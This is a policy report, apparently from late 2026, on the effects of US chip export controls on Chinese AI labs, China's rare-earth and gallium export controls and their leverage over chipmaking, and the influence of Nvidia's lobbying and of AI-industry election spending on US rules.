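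This forecast comes from unnamed people and describes the worst case at the company most exposed to the rule. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and approaching Chinese chip makers. The effect on China as a whole should be smaller. If each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, as in the estimate based on IFP's figures, China would be set back by only about six weeks if it lost the quarter of its compute that it rents. A laboratory that lost much of its own compute would be set back further than this average, because it cannot train a flagship model on its competitors' chips.

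Restrictions on distillation also take effect sooner than restrictions on compute. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation affects post-training, the later stage that refines a model, and so soon delays intermediate releases. Losing compute affects pretraining, so the effect appears in the next generation of models. But distillation is hard to stop everywhere at once. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun training on the outputs of Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy.

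Beijing also limits purchases of Nvidia chips, so US export controls explain only part of China's chip shortage. Stan reported that the H200s Washington had licensed were still not reaching Chinese buyers in September 2026. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so fewer than 900,000 of them would match the combined processing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing has turned them away, accepting slower progress now in return for guaranteed demand for its own chip makers. Its restrictions explain little of the shortage of Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars, or the shortage of rented computing capacity.

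The export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, by months rather than years. The evidence on the quantity of compute is strong, but the evidence on the models built with it is much weaker. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should become clear then whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The controls could therefore work for several years but leave Washington with less influence afterwards.

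### Whether they make anyone safer

In its statement on the November rule, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to protect national security and stop companies from evading existing restrictions. Slowing a rival does not necessarily make AI less dangerous, and BIS has not claimed that it does. Nobody appears to have measured how the controls affect safety spending on either side, so any conclusion about their effect on safety depends on reasoning about how they might work.

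The most plausible benefit of export controls is that they delay Chinese open models. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open models, which nobody can recall after release. If an American laboratory finds that its new model can break into most software, other companies have roughly four months, the lag Epoch AI measured for open models, to repair their systems before anyone can run something similar. Each month that the controls delay the next Kimi model gives them another month. This benefit doesn't require any laboratory to become more careful, but it does depend on companies using the delay to fix their defences. Semafor's technology editor doubts that governments can stop software at the border and would rather rely on the defences alone.

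Export controls could make Chinese laboratories more or less cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that loses access to cheap compute becomes safer if θ is high and more dangerous if it is low. A laboratory with too few chips for its next flagship model might also cut safety testing first, because testing doesn't attract customers. There is no public evidence that Chinese laboratories have done this because of the controls.

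While American laboratories compete with each other, they have little reason to become more cautious when their lead widens. Similarly, in the table above, quadrupling the rival's compute price lowers the risk from the unrestricted developer by only 0.4 percentage points when θ = 2 and by about one point when θ = 0.5.

The November rule may also deprive Washington of a way to supervise Chinese laboratories. While Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, the United States could in principle have made access depend on safety tests or on reports about large training runs, but it has not done so. The conditions for licensed sales in January concerned the buyer, the number of chips and their technical capabilities. Once Chinese laboratories train on Huawei chips at home, American licences will not cover the chips they use, and safety conditions will need Beijing's consent. BIS could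 still attach safety conditions to the licences it considers before 17 February.

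## How much leverage rare-earth supply gives over AI

China refines most of the world's rare earths, and it answers American chip controls mainly by restricting mineral exports. Cutting off rare earths would affect American AI laboratories more slowly than a ban on chip sales affects Chinese ones, because AI processors contain hardly any rare earths. Most of the rare earths in the supply chain are used earlier, in the machines that make chips.

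### Magnets, coatings and polishing powders

The strongest permanent magnets consist mainly of iron and neodymium, and manufacturers add dysprosium or terbium to those that must withstand heat. Motors with such magnets carry wafers around chip factories and position them inside lithography machines. Hard drives need small rare-earth magnets to spin the disks and move the reading arm, according to Wafer World, which sells silicon wafers. Some cooling fans also contain them.

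Engineers can replace some of these magnets. Solid-state drives have no motor, and many fans run on ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths. Induction motors need no permanent magnets. But the alternatives usually involve trade-offs in size, efficiency or precision, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* (2026). They are therefore least suitable where a machine has to place a wafer very accurately. TSMC has asked suppliers about rare-earth-free motors for its factory-automation equipment, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026), but has not yet introduced them widely.

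Yttrium is used more directly in making chips. An etching machine carves circuits into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the inside of the machine. Particles that break off can land on the wafer and ruin chips, as 王 explains in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. Equipment makers therefore coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide. Yttrium coatings also protect the blades of gas turbines, which supply electricity to some data centres.

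Chip factories polish the layers of a wafer flat with a liquid full of fine particles, often of cerium oxide. For some steps they can use silica or alumina instead. Cerium is the most plentiful rare earth, and the law firm Pillsbury (2025) does not include it in its lists of controlled elements, so polishing powders give Beijing little leverage at present.

Two scarcer elements are used in communications equipment. Erbium amplifies light in long fibre-optic cables, and scandium goes into radio chips for 5G phones and base stations. The United States produces no scandium, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters that the country had no working source outside China, according to Taipei Times (2026). A scandium shortage could therefore stop production of some radio chips, which are not used to train AI models.

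AI accounts for little of the demand for rare earths. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by the Oregon Group, a research firm, the growth of data centres will by 2030 require rare earths equal to 3 per cent of world demand in 2024. *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread* (Jackson, Lampert and colleagues, 2025) puts American yttrium imports for all industries at about 470 tonnes in 2024. At the price outside China in November 2026, about $1,150 a kilogram, that amount would cost $540 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Chip makers can therefore afford almost any price for yttrium and are in trouble only if nobody will sell it to them.

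### Gallium and germanium

Data centres use gallium and germanium in different components from rare earths. Gallium compounds go into efficient power converters and the lasers that send data through optical cables. Germanium goes into the glass of high-performance optical fibre, a use in which the IEA sees few substitutes for it. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres could need up to 10 per cent of today's gallium supply by 2030, a much larger share than for rare earths.

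A shortage of either metal would make data centres more expensive, but it would probably not stop factories from making AI processors, which contain at most traces of them. Power converters can use ordinary silicon instead, though this wastes more electricity. The United States imports all its gallium, according to The Northern Miner's *US mineral supply vulnerable to China chokehold*, but Canada is one of its leading suppliers.

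### How long factories could manage without supplies

Nobody outside the companies knows how much yttrium they hold. In November 2025, six industry sources gave Jackson and colleagues estimates ranging from one to 12 months' supply. One trader's stock had fallen from 200 tonnes to five. A year later chip factories were still running, so the lowest estimates were either wrong or applied only to some companies. In October, Dünya's *Çin'in itriyum kısıtlaması Japonya'da üretimi tehdit ediyor* (2026) reported warnings that Japan's yttrium could run out within months. Japan's economy minister denied this, but the government does not publish the size of its reserves.

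ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2025 that the company had inventory and alternatives, according to Reuters' *ASML CFO says decline in China sales not linked with previous stockpiling* (2025). He was more worried about limits on trade over the next three years.

An existing factory could keep making chips for some time without new magnets because its motors already contain them, but it would have difficulty replacing failed motors or expanding. Yttrium is a more immediate problem because the coatings that contain it wear out. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson and colleagues that a shortage would raise costs, slow production and make equipment less efficient, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely. The likely effects of a complete cut-off, once stocks had run out, are as follows.

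| Material | Use | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching machines | More faulty chips and higher costs, then stoppages unless another coating works |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in motors | Late machines and spare parts, so factories expand more slowly |
| Scandium | Radio chips for 5G | Production of those chips could stop, but not of AI processors |
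| Erbium | Amplifiers in long optical cables | Higher costs and delays in linking data centres |
| Cerium | Polishing powders | Serious for some polishing steps, but China does not restrict it |
| Gallium | Power converters and lasers | Higher costs |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | Higher costs and slower cable-laying |

### Three rounds of controls

On 3 December 2024, just after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials. It also barred American military users from buying any Chinese "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

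The second round was about tariffs. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most countries, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement applies to buyers in every country and covers magnets that contain these elements. Exports fell sharply, and according to the IEA, some car makers had to cut production or temporarily close plants. China and the United States reached a tariff truce in Switzerland in May, but China delayed the licences and the two governments had to negotiate a new framework in London in June, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025).

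The third round began after Washington announced its "affiliates rule" on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. Ten days later, China published six notices restricting five more rare earths, including erbium, along with processing equipment, technology and battery materials.

The most far-reaching of them was China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between countries outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The listed goods are magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, parts that contain such magnets, and the metal targets from which factories deposit thin films on wafers. The list does not include finished chips or yttrium oxide, so the rule would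 have affected chip makers mainly through their machines.

The threshold is so low that price changes could push goods over it. Suppose a $500 motor unit contains 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.04 per cent of its value. The unit needs no licence. If the price of dysprosium rises fivefold, the metal is worth $1, or about 0.2 per cent, and the manufacturer has to apply for one. Beijing could therefore bring more goods under the rule by restricting supply, which would raise prices.

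Chinese officials would have decided case by case on licence applications involving logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips of at least 256 layers, the equipment and materials for making them, and AI research with potential military uses. Military buyers would in principle have been refused licences. Beijing thus gave officials wide discretion to delay supplies for advanced chips and civilian AI, but did not ban them. A person familiar with ASML told Bloomberg that the company's shipments could be several weeks late, according to The Japan Times.

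### The truce and the controls that remained

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. On 7 November China suspended the six October notices until 10 November 2026, and two days later it suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year in return. The licensing of foreign-made goods never took effect, because China suspended it before its start date of 1 December 2025.

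China kept its other controls throughout. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths it listed in April 2025, and for gallium and germanium. The ban on supplying American military users also continues. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) lists controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium as still in force.

The two governments have described the deal differently. The White House said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls and issue general licences, which would let companies ship repeatedly without applying each time. The Chinese announcements that Pillsbury examined did not mention general licences. After another summit in May 2026, the White House dropped the phrase "effectively eliminate" and said only that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's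 *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets the dropped phrase as implicit acceptance that the licensing would stay. Beijing's summary of the summit did not mention rare earths, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026).

In November 2026 both governments briefly extended the truce. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. The truce ends on 10 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on China. Trump and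 Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### What happened to exports and prices

Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reports that total Chinese exports of rare earths had almost recovered by May 2026, but exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still about 50 per cent below their level in the year before the April 2025 controls. The amounts are often only tens of tonnes, so they barely show in the total.

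Yttrium shipments to the United States fell much more steeply. China sent 17 tonnes of yttrium products there in the eight months after the controls began, down 95 per cent from 333 tonnes in the eight months before. About 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide arrived in March 2026, none in May or June, and 29 tonnes in July. The Reuters column *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) argues that Beijing releases just enough to avoid a full confrontation. The timing only partly fits this theory, because supplies resumed shortly before the Busan summit but no yttrium arrived in the month of the May summit.

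Exporters' caution may explain some of the shortage. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence, because they fear a buyer will pass the material to a restricted user.

Japan has suffered more than the United States since November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about defending Taiwan. In the first nine months of 2026, China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. At the Chinese price of about $9,100 a tonne, the lost sales are worth only $8 million. Beijing can therefore put pressure on much of Japanese industry at almost no cost to its exporters.

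Prices outside China have risen far above those inside it. The first column of figures comes from the price agency Argus, as cited by Reuters, and the second from a Bloomberg report that 王 cites.

| Rare earth | Price rise outside China, April 2025 to May 2026 | Price outside China compared with the Chinese price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium | Four- to fivefold | About 20 times as high |
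| Terbium | Four- to fivefold | About 8 times as high |
| Yttrium | About 140-fold | About 125 times as high |

Magnet prices have risen less than the prices of these metals, because the metals make up only part of a magnet's cost. By May 2026 manufacturers were paying 1.5 to three times as much for magnets as before the controls. The effect on finished goods is smaller still. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the price of a car.

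Gallium and germanium have also stayed expensive abroad, although China has suspended its ban on sales to the United States. In spring 2026 the IEA found that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. By November gallium cost 12 times as much abroad. China's ordinary licensing can evidently keep supplies tight without a ban.

Traders even respond to controls that are not in force. According to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), the European price of erbium was 50 per cent higher in August 2026 than in early June because buyers feared that the October 2025 controls would return in November.

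### Damage to chip makers and their suppliers

No chip factory or data centre is known to have stopped work for lack of rare earths. TSMC reported its sixth consecutive quarter of record profit in October 2026. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in the autumn that its production was unaffected, and TrendForce cited a report that Japanese chip-equipment makers had not faced major disruption by August.

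Suppliers earlier in the supply chain have had more trouble. Taipei Times reported in February 2026 that two North American companies that make yttrium coatings had temporarily stopped production, and that one had turned away smaller customers to keep supplying larger ones, including engine makers. The Japanese magnet maker Proterial received no new licences between November 2025 and July 2026. American chip makers waited longer for scandium licences and asked the US government for help.

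The clearest case involving chips partly hurt China itself. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, had planned to buy Chinese yttrium, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell that to Chinese makers of chip equipment. It opened a sales office in Shenyang, China, in April 2026, but by August it had too little yttrium to export and was considering closing the office.

China also needs foreign chip-making tools, which may make it reluctant to cut off rare-earth supplies to the companies that make them. Chinese exports of rare earths and related products to Japan were 43.8 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while those to the Netherlands, where ASML is based, were 121.4 per cent higher. TrendForce reports speculation that Beijing is protecting its trade in chip equipment. The figures are weak evidence of that, because Dutch ports forward many goods to other countries.

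### Why Chinese refiners might prefer open trade

State-owned groups, led by China Rare Earth Group and Northern Rare Earth, dominate the country's production. China's export controls protect the government's leverage better than the groups' profits. A tonne of yttrium oxide sells for about $9,100 in China and $1.15 million in Europe, so a refiner that could export freely would earn far more until the extra supply brought the foreign price down.

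Chinese companies that process the metals have more to gain. Exporters need no licence for some finished products, such as certain coating powders, so foreign customers have a reason to buy those from China instead of the raw oxide. Several Chinese companies are developing yttrium powders and coatings for etching machines. 王 expects some customers to stay with these companies even after Japanese suppliers can get yttrium again, although their products must first pass the customers' tests.

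### How public money protects miners outside China

New mines and refineries outside China need high prices for many years, but Beijing could lower prices within months by issuing more licences. Few investors will take that risk alone, so governments have taken on part of it.

MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, has received the most complete protection. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought $400 million of its shares and became its largest shareholder. The department also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, for ten years. Its loan office is lending the company another $150 million so that it can also separate heavier rare earths such as dysprosium, and the department has agreed to buy a planned magnet factory's entire output for ten years.

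A price floor costs the government most when plentiful Chinese supplies push prices down. If the market price is $88 a kilogram, as it was in 2025, the government owes the company $22 per kilogram, or $22 million on 1,000 tonnes. In April 2026 the North American price was $120, which is above the floor, so the government would have owed nothing. The company earns well while rivalry keeps prices high, and taxpayers cover much of the loss if the rivalry ends and prices fall.

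USA Rare Earth has a similar guarantee for its project in Brazil. A buyer backed by the US government has agreed to purchase the project's output for 15 years, with minimum prices for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. The contract sets no minimum for yttrium, even though its price has risen the most. 王 explains that car and motor manufacturers will need magnets for decades, whereas the yttrium price mainly reflects the shortage outside China and could collapse when exports resume.

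The missing guarantee may help explain why new yttrium supplies are arriving slowly. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado on 9 November 2026, mainly for customers to test. The Australian company Lynas, which already separates dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, plans to produce yttrium there by 2028. The French company Solvay expects its first yttrium-containing ore concentrates from Brazil in 2028. The Indiana company ReElement said in November 2025 that by March 2026 it would be producing at a rate of 400 tonnes a year, nearly enough to cover American imports. Yttrium was still scarce and its price still rising long after March, so ReElement has evidently not ended the shortage.

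Other public support is growing. The US government put about $1 billion into minerals projects in 2025, according to The Deep Dive (2026), and announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals in February 2026. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China within ten months. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) calls this overly optimistic, since China has 94 per cent of magnet production and most of the refining. Mines alone would not be enough. By 2035, the IEA expects announced projects outside the leading producer to provide nearly 50,000 tonnes of mining capacity but only about 18,000 tonnes for metals, alloys and magnets, so some of those miners might still have to sell to Chinese customers.

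Like other makers of substitutes, MP Materials and Lynas gain from lasting rivalry. If cheap Chinese supplies returned, they could ruin a new refinery that had no price floor within a year or two.

Rivalry can also hurt these companies. In June 2026 China put MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and eight other American companies on its export control list, as Seth reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* Chinese exporters may no longer supply them with dual-use goods, and nobody in any country may pass such goods on to them. Beijing was retaliating for the Pentagon's labeling of leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. The choice of targets also served a longer-term purpose, because if MP Materials and USA Rare Earth have to find other suppliers of refining equipment or materials, American substitutes will take longer to arrive and China's leverage will last longer.

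### What Beijing has gained

China's clearest success is the suspension of the affiliates rule, which would have cut off many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese technology companies from American goods. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that suspension and China's suspension of its own measures in the same statement, so they were plainly an exchange. But the rule was only ten days old when Beijing responded. Each government mostly suspended measures it had just introduced, and the older American chip controls stayed in place.

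It is less clear that minerals led to Washington's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The approval came a month after the truce began, but Nvidia had its own reasons to seek it. Beijing then limited purchases of the chip, which would be surprising if China had traded minerals for access to it.

The events of November 2026 show the limits of this leverage more clearly. When American officials raised rare-earth supplies in a call on 6 November, the Chinese side turned the conversation to recent American restrictions, according to 王. Beijing also warned that it would respond if Washington restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. The American rule, the most important new chip restriction of the year, took effect on 19 November anyway, and five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. China may still retaliate when the truce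 ends in January.

China's rare-earth supply has helped it delay US tariffs. The loss of rare earths in spring 2025 gave Washington a strong reason to negotiate, and supplies were part of the deals in Switzerland and London. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff that October but never imposed it. Washington nevertheless announced the new 20 per cent tariff while rare earths were still scarce. The United States also has leverage. It has warned that it may limit exports of jet engines to the Chinese aircraft maker Comac because the yttrium shortage is affecting production, according to Realtid's *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*.

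China's mineral controls have helped it block or delay new American measures, but the main chip controls remain. Its leverage from yttrium could last until at least 2028, when Lynas and Solvay expect new supplies. Its leverage from magnets would weaken sooner if TSMC and other manufacturers found motors that worked without rare earths.

There is no public evidence that either government has used mineral supplies to obtain AI safety terms. The talks in October 2025 covered tariffs, export controls, port fees and farm purchases. In September 2026, yttrium was on the summit agenda and the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has linked the two subjects. The AI clause in Notice 61 concerned military uses and did not require anyone to test a model or limit its training.

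Beijing could add such conditions to its licences, since applicants already have to declare who will use the material. But the applicants are mostly makers of magnets, coatings and machines, several steps up the supply chain from any AI laboratory, and they could not promise how a laboratory would train its models. If China refused them supplies, the resulting chip shortage would affect all laboratories, however careful they were.

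## How far company interests have shaped AI and chip rules

The US government approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, which suited both the president, who was in the middle of a trade truce, and Nvidia, which wanted Chinese customers. Lobbying matters much less than it seems to if officials would have made such decisions anyway, but if companies can change them, their commercial interests affect how much compute each country gets and which safety rules developers face.

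### Telling influence from agreement

A company's influence is the difference between what a government decided and what it would have decided without the company's efforts. Nobody can observe what it would have decided, but four facts help in estimating it: what the company asked for beforehand, what access it had or how much it spent, what the government decided, and whether officials already wanted the same thing. A reversal soon after a company's appeal is much better evidence of influence than a decision officials had long favoured. A company's defeats also help because they show what it could not get.

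If officials would approve a sale 70 per cent of the time without lobbying and 80 per cent with it, lobbying makes the difference in one approval out of eight. If they would approve it 20 per cent of the time without lobbying and 80 per cent with it, lobbying makes the difference in six out of eight. The company succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both cases, so its success rate alone does not measure the effect of lobbying.

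Lobbying spending is a poor measure of power because it can be worth a company's money even if the company expects to change very little. If a company had $5 billion of profit at stake, it would break even on $5 million of lobbying that raised its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

Officials' existing views are the hardest evidence to interpret, because those views may come from industry. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became President Trump's AI adviser. He may agree with investors because of their lobbying, his appointment or a belief they have always shared.

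### What Nvidia won in 2025

The best evidence of company influence is the Trump administration's reversal on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The administration blocked sales of the chip to China in April 2025, then decided that summer to allow them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told Trump that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then defended the sales in similar terms, saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". When the administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware.

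Huang's access to Trump probably mattered more than Nvidia's lobbyists. The company spent $80,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Most of the increase therefore came after the H20 reversal. Trump also cited a call with Huang as one reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco, so he evidently listened to Huang on matters unrelated to chips.

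Some advocates of a hard line on China saw the reversal as a concession before trade talks. The timing fits, since rare-earth exports had collapsed that spring. Both explanations could be true, because Huang's argument would have appealed to a president who wanted a trade deal and needed a reason to think the concession was harmless. Nvidia gained little from the reversal, though, because Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20.

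Nvidia's next success was in Congress, where negotiators removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill in December 2025 after the company opposed it (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chip makers offer their AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. It had support in both parties, and its supporters had tried to attach it to the defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures because it passes every year.

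Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill. The $5 million is more than twice what Nvidia reported for all its lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, so it must cover a longer period or other kinds of spending.

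The White House backed Nvidia's campaign, which makes the company's contribution harder to judge. Officials had a separate motive, because giving American buyers priority by law would have reduced the president's freedom to approve sales or use them in bargaining. The later rule on chip licences, from January 2026, fits that motive, because it also protected American orders but left the decision to the administration.

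Trump approved the H200 sales in the same week that the clause disappeared, and announced that the government would receive 25 per cent. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains how the policy became law. The Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A day later, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers abroad. Chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing, so the tariff appears to be how the government collects its share. It would receive $2.5 billion on $10 billion of chips, which gives it a financial interest in the sales too.

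An opinion column, BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House*, says that Nvidia lobbied for the deal over dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and calls the policy "Silicon Valley First". Trump still withheld Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, however. Democrats are investigating the approvals, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to ask whether political or industry pressure affected the licences. Better evidence may soon come from internal documents, which could show what officials intended before Nvidia approached them. The timing alone cannot show that.

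### Three chip bills in the 2026 defence package

A year later, Nvidia is losing a similar fight. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval legislators needed to attach three chip bills to the final defence package.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad |
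| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Start talks with allies on restricting chip-making tools, then extend American controls to foreign toolmakers |

Congress still has to pass the package and Trump has to sign it. Nvidia would currently lose little, because it has already stopped selling licensed H200s, and its sales of less advanced chips to China were $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2 per cent of revenue. ASML has more at stake, since it expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

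In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues against the bills by citing a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The article also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which calls the proposed tracking methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to install software that can track its processors. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible and suggests that Nvidia expected to lose the fight over the bills.

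Several things changed between the two defence bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, though they do not take control until January. Huang also resigned for 11 days over an affair with a woman whose Singapore company was under investigation for export violations. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), US intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing calls unfounded. The bills' sponsors used the scandal to press for them. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI Overwatch Act in January by 42 votes to 2, over Sacks's objections, so the scandal helped a bill that already had strong support.

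The White House also did not defend Nvidia as it had in 2025. It did not endorse the bills, but it added the language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, and Trump had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. Nvidia's defeat, like its victory in 2025, therefore partly reflects what the president already wanted.

Toolmakers did slightly better. An earlier version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the latest version would let them apply for permission. Companies may be able to change valuable clauses in a bill even when they cannot stop it.

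### The fight over state AI laws

Companies that sell AI throughout the United States would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, especially if those rules are light. A clause in Trump's budget bill in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), summarising an investigation by Politico, attributes the clause to large technology companies' influence in the administration.

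The Senate removed the moratorium clause by 99 votes to 1 that July, but the margin understates the industry's strength. A day earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have kept a version of the clause. She abandoned the compromise within 24 hours and the clause failed, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes.

Sacks then pursued the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order and a Justice Department task force on AI litigation remain in place, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court, so the industry got a weaker version of what the Senate had refused. In 2026 the White House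 asked Congress for a national framework that would override much of the state legislation.

Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. Even the critical BusinessWorld column accepts that differing state laws make AI slower and more complicated to build. But a single national law could be strict, so supporting one does not by itself show that a company wants weak rules. A better test is whether the company would accept a national law at least as demanding as the strongest state laws.

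Congress is now unlikely to broadly override state AI laws. WilmerHale notes that most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, and that 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to protect state laws. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the latest outline of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the safety of powerful models, would generally let states enforce rules at least as protective as its own.

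### What the election money bought

After the Senate vote, investors and AI executives turned to elections, launching a network of super PACs called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigning if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light federal rules that override state laws, while a rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which compared the two networks soon after the November 2026 elections.

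| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (two other races not yet called) | 10 |

Four people supplied over 99 per cent of the money raised by Leading the Future's main committee in 2025 and the first three months of 2026. The committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, and another $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Federal Election Commission records (FEC, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

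Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* calculates from the filings that the network spent $37.3 million directly for or against candidates in 50 races. The $54 million figure is higher, probably because it includes other costs. The filings do not cover all the network's money, because its non-profit arm does not have to name its donors.

The safety side's donors are harder to identify than those of the industry's main campaign committee. Public First's parent organisation, a non-profit, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that about half came from Anthropic, but most of the other donors are not public. The Public First super PAC had raised only $4.9 million by the end of September.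 Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that at least $3.1 million of this came from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it, so its higher success rate does not show that it had more influence. The contested races give a better idea of what the money could do. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent less won. The network also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped because OpenAI employees objected so strongly.

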